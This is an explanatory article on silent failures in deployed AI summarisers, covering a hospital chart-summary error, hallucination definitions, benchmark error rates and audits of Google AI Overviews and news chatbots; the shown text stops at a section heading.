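# Silent failure in deployed AI: why people trust wrong outputs, and how the errors can be detected

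## What a silent failure is

A silent failure in an AI system is a wrong or inadequate output that triggers no error message and that the person receiving it doesn't appear to notice. The problem is most serious when AI condenses other people's writing, as in the paragraph above a page of search results, a chatbot's answer about the news, or the summary of a patient's record that a doctor reads before seeing the patient. These texts are usually fluent, so an incorrect one reads much like a correct one.

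One such error turned up at UC San Diego Health in 2024, when ten physicians tried out a tool that summarises patient charts inside the hospital's electronic record. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports their comments. One patient had aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and the summary got the severity wrong. According to the physician who caught the error, the cardiology note had "severe" where the summary had "moderate". The paper's discussion section reverses the two words, and nothing else in the paper shows which version is correct. The direction matters for the patient, since doctors often replace a severely narrowed valve but usually just monitor a moderately narrowed one. Either word would look plausible to someone reading only the summary. The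 hospital was testing the tool before release and had asked for feedback, which is probably why anyone compared the summary with the note.

When software crashes, the program stops, the user sees an error page, and an alert goes to the engineer on call. In *FailureAtlas*, a catalogue of faults in the software that passes requests to language models, Pandey and Singh (2026) call such failures loud. Silent failures return the code a web server uses to report success, and they pass every health check. In one of their cases, two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the result back, and the second erased what the first had added. The model then answered from a conversation with turns missing, while every request was marked successful. This was a fault in the software around the model, and engineers can at least reproduce it. Pandey and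 Singh also set aside a category for failures of the model itself, but found no case with good enough evidence to include.

Definitions of silent failure differ slightly. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) counts a failure as silent when an error signal exists somewhere in the system but never reaches a person in usable form. Wu, an independent researcher who runs a personal AI assistant, studied its faults. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page in place of input data, and the language model turned the error text into a confident report on a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Every automated test passed. The stenosis case is harder because the system had no error signal at all. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls a failure invisible when something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of it.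 Most of the failures it found in a large set of chat logs were invisible. Under this definition, silence depends more on the situation than on the text, so a wrong summary is a silent failure only if the doctor reading it doesn't object.

### Where the errors come in

A summarising system typically works in three steps. Software finds documents relevant to the request, a language model writes a text from them, and the system attaches citations. Engineers call the combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, work this way. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a version of Google's Gemini model that writes from retrieved web pages, with links that should let the reader trace each claim to a page. The San Diego tool had fewer steps. The physician picked the notes,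 and the software sent them to the language model GPT-4 with the same fixed instruction for emergency doctors and family doctors.

Errors can come from a model's source, which may be wrong or out of date. In 2025, journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries tested chatbots on news questions for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). When asked about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gizmodo reported that its source was a BBC article from 2006. According to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), Gemini repeated a joke as fact when asked about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute, apparently because it took a comedian's satirical column literally.

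The search can miss information the answer needs. It cuts documents into passages, scores each for similarity to the question, often ranks the best ones again with a second model, and passes only the top few to the model that writes the answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built such a system and sorted its errors into sixteen types by the step that caused them. One of their questions asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search scored it too low and it never reached the model. Another question asked what sentences a court had given to two defendants, M. Cooper and Y. Nelson. The retrieved passages lacked Nelson's sentence, and the answer gave only Cooper's, which was four years. The San Diego tool also missed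 information, because it could handle only 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), counting input and output together, and long charts did not fit. One physician got a summary of only two notes.

Then the model writes, and it can go wrong with the right passages in front of it:

- **Unsupported statement.** Leung and colleagues asked their system for the past medical history of a patient who had been generally healthy, and it produced a history of Parkinson's disease.
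- **Contradiction.** An AI Overview in the sample of Xu and colleagues called Artemis II a mission that orbits the Moon. The cited material explained that the craft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.
- **Omission**, which means that the summary leaves out something important in the source. One San Diego summary passed over a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it summarised listed it.
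- **Right answer to the wrong question.** Asked for the facts of M. Harris's crime, the system of Leung and colleagues replied that Harris was guilty of homicide and had received a life sentence. That was true, but the question was what Harris had done, which was to tamper with a business partner's brakes.

Citations come last, and they bring a fault of their own, the link that does not back its sentence. An AI Overview stated that tickets for the Coachella 2026 festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller, and none of the pages it cited mentions AXS. The tickets may well have been there. But the link shows only where a reader could check the claim, and a reader who did check would have found nothing. (Xu and colleagues label such claims "omitted", meaning absent from the source, which is close to the reverse of an omission by the summary.)

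### Faithful and accurate

A statement is faithful if its source supports it and accurate if it is true of the world, so it can be one without the other. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a single sentence with two unfaithful details. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary placed the election in 2016, which is correct, though the article does not give the year. It also named the candidate "Zac Goldwin", and there is no Conservative MP of that name.

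| | Accurate | Not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. Xu and colleagues found direct confirmation in a cited page. | A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford. Gizmodo gives the date of the source as 2006. |
| **Not faithful** | The mayoral election is in 2016. The article that Maynez and colleagues used does not give the year. | The candidate is "Zac Goldwin". Neither the article nor the world contains this MP. |

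The stenosis error belongs in the bottom right corner, assuming the cardiologist graded the valve correctly. If the cardiologist had misgraded it, a faithful summary would have contained the same mistake.

A hallucination is a statement in generated text that its source does not support. This definition follows Maynez and colleagues, who divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material in the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. "2016" is therefore a hallucination, although it is true. Other authors use the word only for false statements. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formalizes both usages. Let R be the reference text and c any claim in the answer. The faithfulness test flags the answer if R does not give sufficient evidence for some c (R ⊭ c). The factual test flags it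 if R contradicts some c (R ⊨ ¬c), or if some c is a specific, checkable claim and is false. Both tests flag "Goldwin". Only the faithfulness test flags "2016", and only the factual test flags the Oxford trial if R is the old BBC article. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) notes that the verdict depends on which source one takes as authoritative, so a figure for how often a system hallucinates means little without the definition behind it.

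Maynez and colleagues note that researchers have no consensus on whether a true addition is a fault, and they defend additions that improve the summary. That seems fair for a match report. It is much harder to accept in a patient's chart, because the doctor assumes each line is based on something in the record, and a model's correct guesses look just like its wrong ones. One practical option is to judge faithfulness and factuality separately. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) uses instructions that have an AI grader return a true-or-false judgement on each.

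Checks for faithfulness and accuracy can both miss omissions. Every sentence of the summary that left out the transplant work-up could have been faithful and accurate. Kahl and colleagues had written comments on 147 summaries, of which 46 noted missing information and five noted hallucinations or other erroneous statements. They add that "missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations", which suggests that the real difference was larger than the counts. A reader who suspects that a sentence is false can look it up, but to notice an omission, the reader has to know already what is missing or read the notes that the summary was meant to replace.

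### From error to report

The operators of an AI system learn of an error from its users only if someone suspects a problem, checks the output, finds the error and reports it. This sequence draws on the distinctions between skepticism, verification and reliance in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), who say existing studies often conflate the three. They define skepticism as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which a person can attempt without success. Reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision. It needs a separate term because a doctor can doubt a summary and still act on it, or discard it without finding out what was wrong.

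According to Blanchard and colleagues, readers become suspicious either because something in the text looks odd or because they know that this sort of content, such as numbers or medical guidance, tends to be wrong. The changed word in the stenosis summary would not have looked odd, and errors outside medicine can look normal too. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) compares one on-device language model's confident right answers with its confident wrong answers on fifteen features that a user can see, and finds the two groups statistically equivalent. The comparison covers only one model and does not measure how many users were harmed, but it suggests that even a careful reader would be unlikely to pick out that model's wrong answers by how they look. Few readers know where a given system tends to fail, and Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that people seldom stop to judge whether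 a statement is true unless something prompts them.

A doctor who suspects an error has to open the notes to check, which takes the time that the tool was supposed to save. The doctor also has to open the right note. Someone who reads last week's progress note but skips the cardiology visit may still miss the error. Doctors who find an error may not report it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites research that users may not report problems if reporting is too much trouble or if they do not know that they can. Even reported problems can be overlooked. Some San Diego physicians gave a summary a positive rating on the vendor's form and put their criticisms in the free-text box, so a count of ratings alone would have missed them.

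The losses at each step multiply. As a hypothetical example, if half of the readers who reached each of the four steps completed it, one error in sixteen would reach the people who could fix it.

### What the operators can see

Operators need not wait for readers, because they have the system's own records. Observability is how well they can tell from those records what the system is doing, including whether its outputs are right. This is close to the usual definition in software engineering. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that provides tools for collecting such records, describes observability as understanding a system from the outside by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings. The records are mostly logs (timestamped messages), metrics (numbers aggregated over time, such as the error rate) and traces (the path of one request through the system).

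Uptime monitoring covers only whether the service is running, how fast it responds and how many requests end in an error. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put the black shoes in the cart when the customer clicks on them. For AI systems, Rao and colleagues similarly distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended.

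The San Diego comments include both a visible failure and a silent one. One physician complained that a summary took 35 seconds to appear. Any ordinary dashboard would show that delay without a complaint, but it would have recorded the stenosis summary as just another completed request.

Better records only partly solve the problem. In the shoe shop, a program can compare the item clicked with the item in the cart because the right answer is already in the data. For a chart summary, the operators could store the notes, the instruction, the model version and the output, which would include everything needed to spot the swapped word. But a person or another program would still have to compare the summary with the notes and judge which differences matter. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable correct answers to compare against as a main barrier to monitoring whether deployed AI systems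 work.

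## How the error rate of summaries is measured

Researchers who build benchmarks compensate for the missing ground truth by choosing the source themselves. They give a model an article, ask for a summary, and look for statements that the article does not support. They usually report the result as one percentage, called the hallucination rate. Rates from different benchmarks may not be comparable, because benchmarks differ in what they count as an error and in what they divide the errors by.

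### Claims, sentences and summaries

In a hypothetical batch of 100 summaries, each summary has 20 sentences and each sentence makes two claims. Checkers find 30 unsupported claims, each in a different sentence, spread over 26 summaries. The error rate is then 0.75% per claim (30 of 4,000), 1.5% per sentence (30 of 2,000) and 26% per summary. All three figures are correct, and a vendor would probably quote the per-claim rate because it is the lowest. A doctor who reads one summary before seeing a patient cares more about the per-summary rate, which is the chance that a summary from the batch contains at least one unsupported claim.

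A short formula links the sentence rate to the summary rate. If p is the chance that a sentence contains an error, the chance that it is clean is 1 − p. If errors strike independently, the chance that all n sentences are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence has a 1.5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance that a 20-sentence summary has no errors is 0.985²⁰, or about 74%. The other 26% of such summaries would contain at least one error. At the same rate, about 7% of five-sentence summaries and 53% of fifty-sentence summaries would contain an error.

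The assumption that errors are independent is often a poor one. A model that mixes up two people in its second sentence may well repeat the mistake in the next five, and a confusing document can lead to several errors while an easy one leads to none. If errors are clustered like this, the batch would still have 30 bad sentences, but fewer summaries would contain them. If each affected summary had three, only 10 of the 100 would be affected. At most, 30 bad sentences could affect 30 summaries, so the 26% is close to the worst case.

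The error rate per sentence can also be calculated from the rate per summary. If 10% of summaries contain an error, and errors are independent, then about 2.1% of sentences contain an error when summaries are five sentences long, and about 0.5% when they are twenty sentences long. A rate per summary is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the summaries are.

### When people mark the summaries

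The error rate also depends on what counts as an error, and people who mark summaries by hand disagree about that more than one might expect. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked summaries by ten language models. The summarized passages came from a leaderboard run by Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software and employed several of the paper's authors. To save the annotators' time, the team chose passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about many of the summaries.

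The annotators selected and labelled each suspect stretch of text. "Questionable" meant that people might reasonably differ on whether it was a hallucination. "Benign" meant a clear hallucination that a reader would accept because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it. The rest were "unwanted", and were either intrinsic (contradicted by the passage) or extrinsic (neither supported by the passage nor true). Maynez and colleagues use "extrinsic" more broadly, to include correct but unsupported text such as their "2016", which would probably be benign here.

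Even with these definitions, annotators can disagree. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that wrongly says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is unfaithful but true, so one annotator might label it benign and another might label it intrinsic because it contradicts the passage.

The paper measures agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. On summaries that were either consistent with the passage or clearly unwanted, alpha was 0.748. It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign summaries counted as consistent. Both figures are for labels given after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. The paper attributes the low agreement partly to errors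 that even experienced professionals miss.

The hallucination rate depends on which labels count. Each summary took the worst label it received, so one bad phrase could determine its label. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 39% when only unwanted labels counted, 52% with questionable ones added, and 66% with benign ones too. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 49% with only unwanted labels to 84% with all three, and fell from fourth place to a tie for seventh, because many of its additions were benign. A buyer who wanted strict adherence to the source would have ranked the ten models differently from one who only minded falsehoods. The percentages apply only to these deliberately difficult passages, and ordinary documents should produce lower ones.

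Expert marking is slow and expensive, so Vectara's researchers also tried reusing it to help grade new summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, which relies on an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Before grading a new summary, the judge receives other summaries of the same article with the errors that people marked in them. Its best version reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faulty and on sound summaries) of 84% on FaithBench, compared with 69% for the best method without such examples. FaithJudge needs people to have already annotated summaries of the same article, so it suits a benchmark, where every model summarises the same articles, but is not much help with a new patient's chart.

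The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists FaithJudge error rates for 2025 models ranging from 6.26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. A later version of GPT-4o had a rate of 15.85%, far below the 39% to 66% for the earlier version in FaithBench. Probably little of that gap reflects a better model, since FaithJudge uses a machine grader and also covers tasks other than summarising, such as answering questions.

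### A leaderboard for summaries

FaithBench took its passages from Vectara's leaderboard, one of the most widely used sources of hallucination rates. Vectara gives each model an article and tells it to write a summary using only what the article contains. The company's own detection model, HHEM, then compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one invented detail counts the same as one with six.

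A model may also refuse to summarise an article. Vectara leaves refusals out of the error rate. A model could therefore lower its error rate by declining the hard articles, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised. Its ranking of the 25 best models at the launch of the current version included only models that had summarised at least 95% of the articles.

The first version, from 2023, used about 1,000 articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. According to Tamber and colleagues, half had fewer than about 217 words, and a quarter had no more than 42. As models improved, the top scores became too close to distinguish the best models. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields that include law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are straightforward, such as a first-person news piece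 on living with panic attacks, and the rest are dense, such as a passage from a reference manual on how a processor's pins determine its boot order.

Rates on the new set were much higher. Vectara attributes this to longer and more difficult articles. Its breakdowns fit that explanation, since the rate was higher for complex articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with length. But the company also rewrote the instructions slightly and changed the scorer. Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a copy of the old board from August 2025, lists HHEM-2.1 as the scorer, and DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists HHEM-2.3 for the new one. A comparison of one model's old and new rates therefore mixes the effects of several changes, and a higher new rate does not show that the model got worse.

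Some of the rise may come from measuring the error rate per summary, because a longer summary has more sentences that could contain an error. The new instructions cap a summary at 20% of the article's length, which allows about 43 words for a 217-word article and 400 words for a 2,000-word one. If a model made an error in 0.5% of its sentences regardless of the article, about 1% of its two-sentence summaries would contain an error, compared with nearly 10% of its twenty-sentence summaries. Vectara's per-summary figures cannot separate this effect from any real difficulty models have with long texts.

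At the launch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate, 3.3%. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Vectara also found rates above 10% for other models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1. These scores are about a year old, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a model today.

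Vectara notes that stronger models do worse but does not explain why. One possible cause is the instructions, which tell the model not to infer anything. A model trained to reason may add a conclusion that follows from the article but does not appear in it. FaithBench's annotators could label such a sentence benign, but Vectara's rate has no such category. This explanation is a guess, and the FaithJudge results suggest that reasoning models do not do worse on every test. A version of R1 had a rate of 9.78% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had 12.52%, both lower than GPT-4o's 15.85%. How the models rank seems to depend a good deal on the articles and the grader.

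### Tests of what a model knows

Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks test both faithfulness and accuracy. FACTS Grounding, the part that tests answers based on a document, uses three AI judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to grade each answer, according to Tamber and colleagues. The broader FACTS leaderboard also draws on Wikipedia and web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that results differ widely between models and improve when models can use search tools. Google keeps part of the question set private so developers cannot tune their models to it. Still, Hacks/Hackers advises caution about the specific rankings until researchers with no ties to an AI company repeat the work. The same caution applies to Vectara's leaderboard, which advertises a detector the company sells.

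Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on how models answer factual questions, not on how they summarize. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which the model gets a question and no document, search engine or other tool. The questions are hard enough that only an expert in the field should know the answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

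A second model sorts the answers into four classes. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct, because it lacks the decimal place. "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. With i for incorrect answers, p for partially correct ones and a for questions not attempted,

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either answered wrongly or declined, so it measures how readily the model guesses when it does not know. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 10 out of 30, or 33%. If the firm excluded refusals, as Vectara does, and divided by the 80 questions attempted, the rate would be 12.5%. Dividing by all 100 questions would give 10%.

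In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and its GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered more questions correctly than Astra, and the 59% does not mean that Astra was wrong more than half the time.

Fable has overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the test in October according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Fable with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Fable therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. As a share of the 21% of questions it did not get right, this implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, give or take a few points for rounding. That is close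 to Astra's rate, even though Fable has the top score on the test.

A low rate can also mislead. Carbon at medium effort and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model can get a rate this low either by knowing a great deal and admitting what it doesn't know, or by knowing little and declining nearly every question. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would also have had a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

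The figures also depend on the version of the test. The original had 6,000 questions and the current one has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models had not changed.

| | What the model gets | What counts as an error | What the errors are divided by |
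|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | One article | A summary that HHEM scores below 0.5 | Summaries written, without refusals |
| Bao and colleagues | One short passage, chosen because detectors disagreed | A summary whose worst label is unwanted (or, on wider counts, questionable or benign) | All summaries of the chosen passages |
| Jackson and colleagues | A hard question and no document | A wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly, with refusals |

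Astra's 59% thus measures guessing from memory, a matter of accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% measures straying from a text the model was given, a matter of faithfulness. A model that declines a question about coal coke when it lacks the answer may well also stick to an article, but neither rate can be calculated from the other.

### What the scores leave out

The largest gap in these measurements is that they don't count omissions. A summary that copied only the first sentence of an article would almost certainly pass Vectara's test, and a model that did this every time would top the ranking. FaithBench has no label for missing material either, because its annotators could select only text that was present. Yet the San Diego physicians commented on missing information far more often than on false statements.

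Tests that count omissions can detect changes that a hallucination rate would miss. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, and Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to answers that leave out key facts more often. The firm also runs a medical test of 60 questions about long, fragmented patient records. To pass, an answer must be judged complete and free of contradictions with the record by a majority of three AI judges. Someone has to decide in advance what a complete answer contains, which is probably why this kind of grading is less common than checking for false statements.

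The error rate also doesn't measure severity. Vectara's leaderboard counts a summary with a misspelt name the same as one with the wrong grade of valve disease. FaithBench ranks its labels from consistent to unwanted, but by how clear and how acceptable a hallucination is, not by what would happen if someone acted on it. A legal benchmark on Artificial Analysis' site partly accounts for severity by giving no credit to work that contains a "material" hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. The judges have to decide what is material, and on borderline cases they may agree no more often than FaithBench's annotators did.

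Finally, the test documents differ from those people bring to these systems. Half of FaithBench's passages had between 106 and 380 words, and the source datasets included some written to trick models, for example by combining two people in the same profession. Bao and colleagues also removed passages that contradicted themselves or contained stray captions and advertisements. That made sense for annotation, but web pages often contain captions and advertisements, and the notes in a patient's chart sometimes contradict each other. Vectara's newer articles are longer and more varied, but the company keeps them private to prevent developers from training on them, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the articles resemble their own files. DEV.co recommends testing a model on a sample of one's own documents before using it.

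Such a sample should go through the whole system, including the search. Vectara gives each model the complete article, so its test cannot detect errors that occur when the search misses a passage, as with the typhoon question, or when a chart is too long for the tool, as in San Diego.

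## Error rates in search and news summaries

Four audits have tested finished products, including their search step, by asking them questions rather than giving them documents chosen in advance. Three examined Google's AI Overviews: one by Xu and colleagues, one by a team at Northwestern University and one by the AI startup Oumi. The fourth, by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, examined chatbots' answers about the news. The main error rates they reported range from 9% to 45%. Most of that range probably comes from differences in the questions, in what counted as an error and in what the auditors checked the text against, so the figures are a poor guide to which product is worst.

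### Claims the cited pages don't support

Xu and colleagues ran the largest audit. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending searches from a location in the United States, and Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1, split each overview into the smallest claims that could be judged separately and compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0% of all claims, nothing in the retrieved text addressed the claim. For the other 4.1%, a cited page usually contradicted the claim, though sometimes the cited pages disagreed with each other. Two annotators rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

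The average overview made about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews contained at least one claim that the auditors could not trace to its sources. If the errors had been independent of one another, that share would have been about 78%.

Some of those claims were probably fine. The researchers could not read pages on social media and video sites, including YouTube and Facebook, which were among the five sites Google cited most. If such pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Google also took temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the researchers' software fetched the cited pages. More than half of the claims in the climate category failed, largely for this reason.

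Support was much worse in the Northwestern audit. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with physician-written marking criteria for each question. The team checked the citations with HallOumi, a detection model made by Oumi, which classified 47.1% of cited statements as supported. HallOumi was stricter than human coders, and after correcting for its errors the team estimated that 56.7% were supported (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages gave.

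About 43% of cited statements lacked support here, compared with only 11% of claims in the larger audit. The subject alone cannot explain this gap, because health was the best category for Xu and colleagues, with 94.8% of claims supported, though it contained only 74 overviews. The HealthBench questions were harder, averaging 44 words, and many were whole conversations run together. That doesn't fully explain the gap either, because HallOumi's support rate rose only to 49.9% when Agnoli and colleagues kept just the short, single questions.

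The rule for what counts as support probably matters more. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview backed it. Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to that particular statement, so a correct fact with the wrong link would pass the first test and fail the second. (In another respect they were lenient. Their unit was a whole paragraph or bullet point, which passed if at least half of its factual sentences did.)

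Oumi applied a still narrower standard in its audit for *The New York Times*, which used short factual questions and a newer version of the HallOumi detector. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that the company compared each claim with the passages that Google's links point to, not with the full pages, and found 67% of 4,876 claims supported. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have drawn on other text in the same pages. Much of the remaining third could therefore be supported elsewhere on those pages. Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi, and the one manual check of the detector that Webb describes in detail covered 25 overviews.

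### How often the answer is wrong

Oumi tested Google's AI overviews with SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* article, reports 4,326 searches in each of two rounds. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. One wrong answer gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986.

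The 91% figure is based on fewer searches than the article suggests. Webb's account shows results for 1,609 questions, because Oumi kept only the overviews for which it could find every cited passage. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5, checked only the answer to the question, so an overview with the right year and a false aside counted as correct. Google may also generate a new overview each time someone enters a query, so a question answered wrongly in the test might have been answered correctly a few seconds later.

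Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Webb replies to the first objection that Google has its own corrected version, with about a quarter of the questions, and that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. This only partly answers the objection, since three points would be a third of the 9% error rate. Google's second objection is stronger, because many everyday searches are surely easier than finding the year a museum opened. The 9% figure may well be too high for ordinary use, though it may be too low for questions with no single settled answer, which SimpleQA does not cover.

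Health questions often have no known answer to check against, so Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark each overview against criteria written by physicians. For 2,065 overviews, the physicians had named in advance at least one claim that would be inaccurate or potentially harmful, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim. One criterion warned against advising blood-level checks every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. The 22.2% rate does not apply to health overviews in general, because the physicians did not write such warnings for every question and presumably wrote them where they expected problems.

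A vaguer check missed many of these errors. Some questions had a general criterion that the answer should contain no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of the overviews graded on it passed. Of the passing overviews that were also checked against specific warnings from physicians, 28% contained something the physicians had warned against. The grader seems to have found errors far more readily when it had a description of what to look for, but few operators of a live system will have such a description for each question.

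The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and stated errors for only 11%, so the accuracy score does not mean that nearly half of what the overviews stated was false. OpenAI designed the criteria for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer than a typical overview, so some of the omissions are due to the overviews' shorter format.

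### News answers

In the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 shared questions in 14 languages in May and June 2025. Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant issue in 45%. The study left out AI Overviews because Google often did not show one for current news.

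That figure covers several kinds of fault. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant issues in 31% of answers, including links that did not support the claim and answers with no sources at all. Significant accuracy issues affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about double the rate of any other assistant, but nearly all of the difference came from its sourcing. The rate of accuracy issues was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants. The 20% figure is the better measure of how often a news answer is materially wrong. In one of the plainer errors, Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

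The result also depended on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The organisers took their questions from real audience searches and did not select for difficulty, but a list with more simple factual questions and fewer developing stories would have produced a lower overall rate. They also told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. The broadcasters compete with these products for readers, and although hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four, it could not rule out harsh grading of them all.

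These results are a year and a half old, from when ChatGPT was running GPT-4o. The study's only evidence of a trend comes from the BBC, whose share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The two rounds used different questions and partly different product versions, so the comparison is rough. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The 2025 figures were still being cited the following summer, for example in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

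The closest thing to a newer test is Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and graded the answers by hand. The answers to many questions were reliable, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, which the broadcasters had also found often. Several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

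| | Questions | Checked against | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Every page the overview cites | Grok 4.1 | 11.0% of claims unsupported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, often long | Pages attached to the statement | HallOumi, corrected for its errors | 43.3% of cited statements unsupported |
| Webb, support | Short factual questions | Passages the links point to | HallOumi++ | 33% of claims unsupported |
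| Webb, accuracy | The same | Known answers | GPT-5 | 9% of answers wrong |
| EBU | News questions | Cited sources and journalists' knowledge | 271 journalists | 45% of answers with a significant issue, 20% on accuracy |

### Whether a supported answer is a correct one

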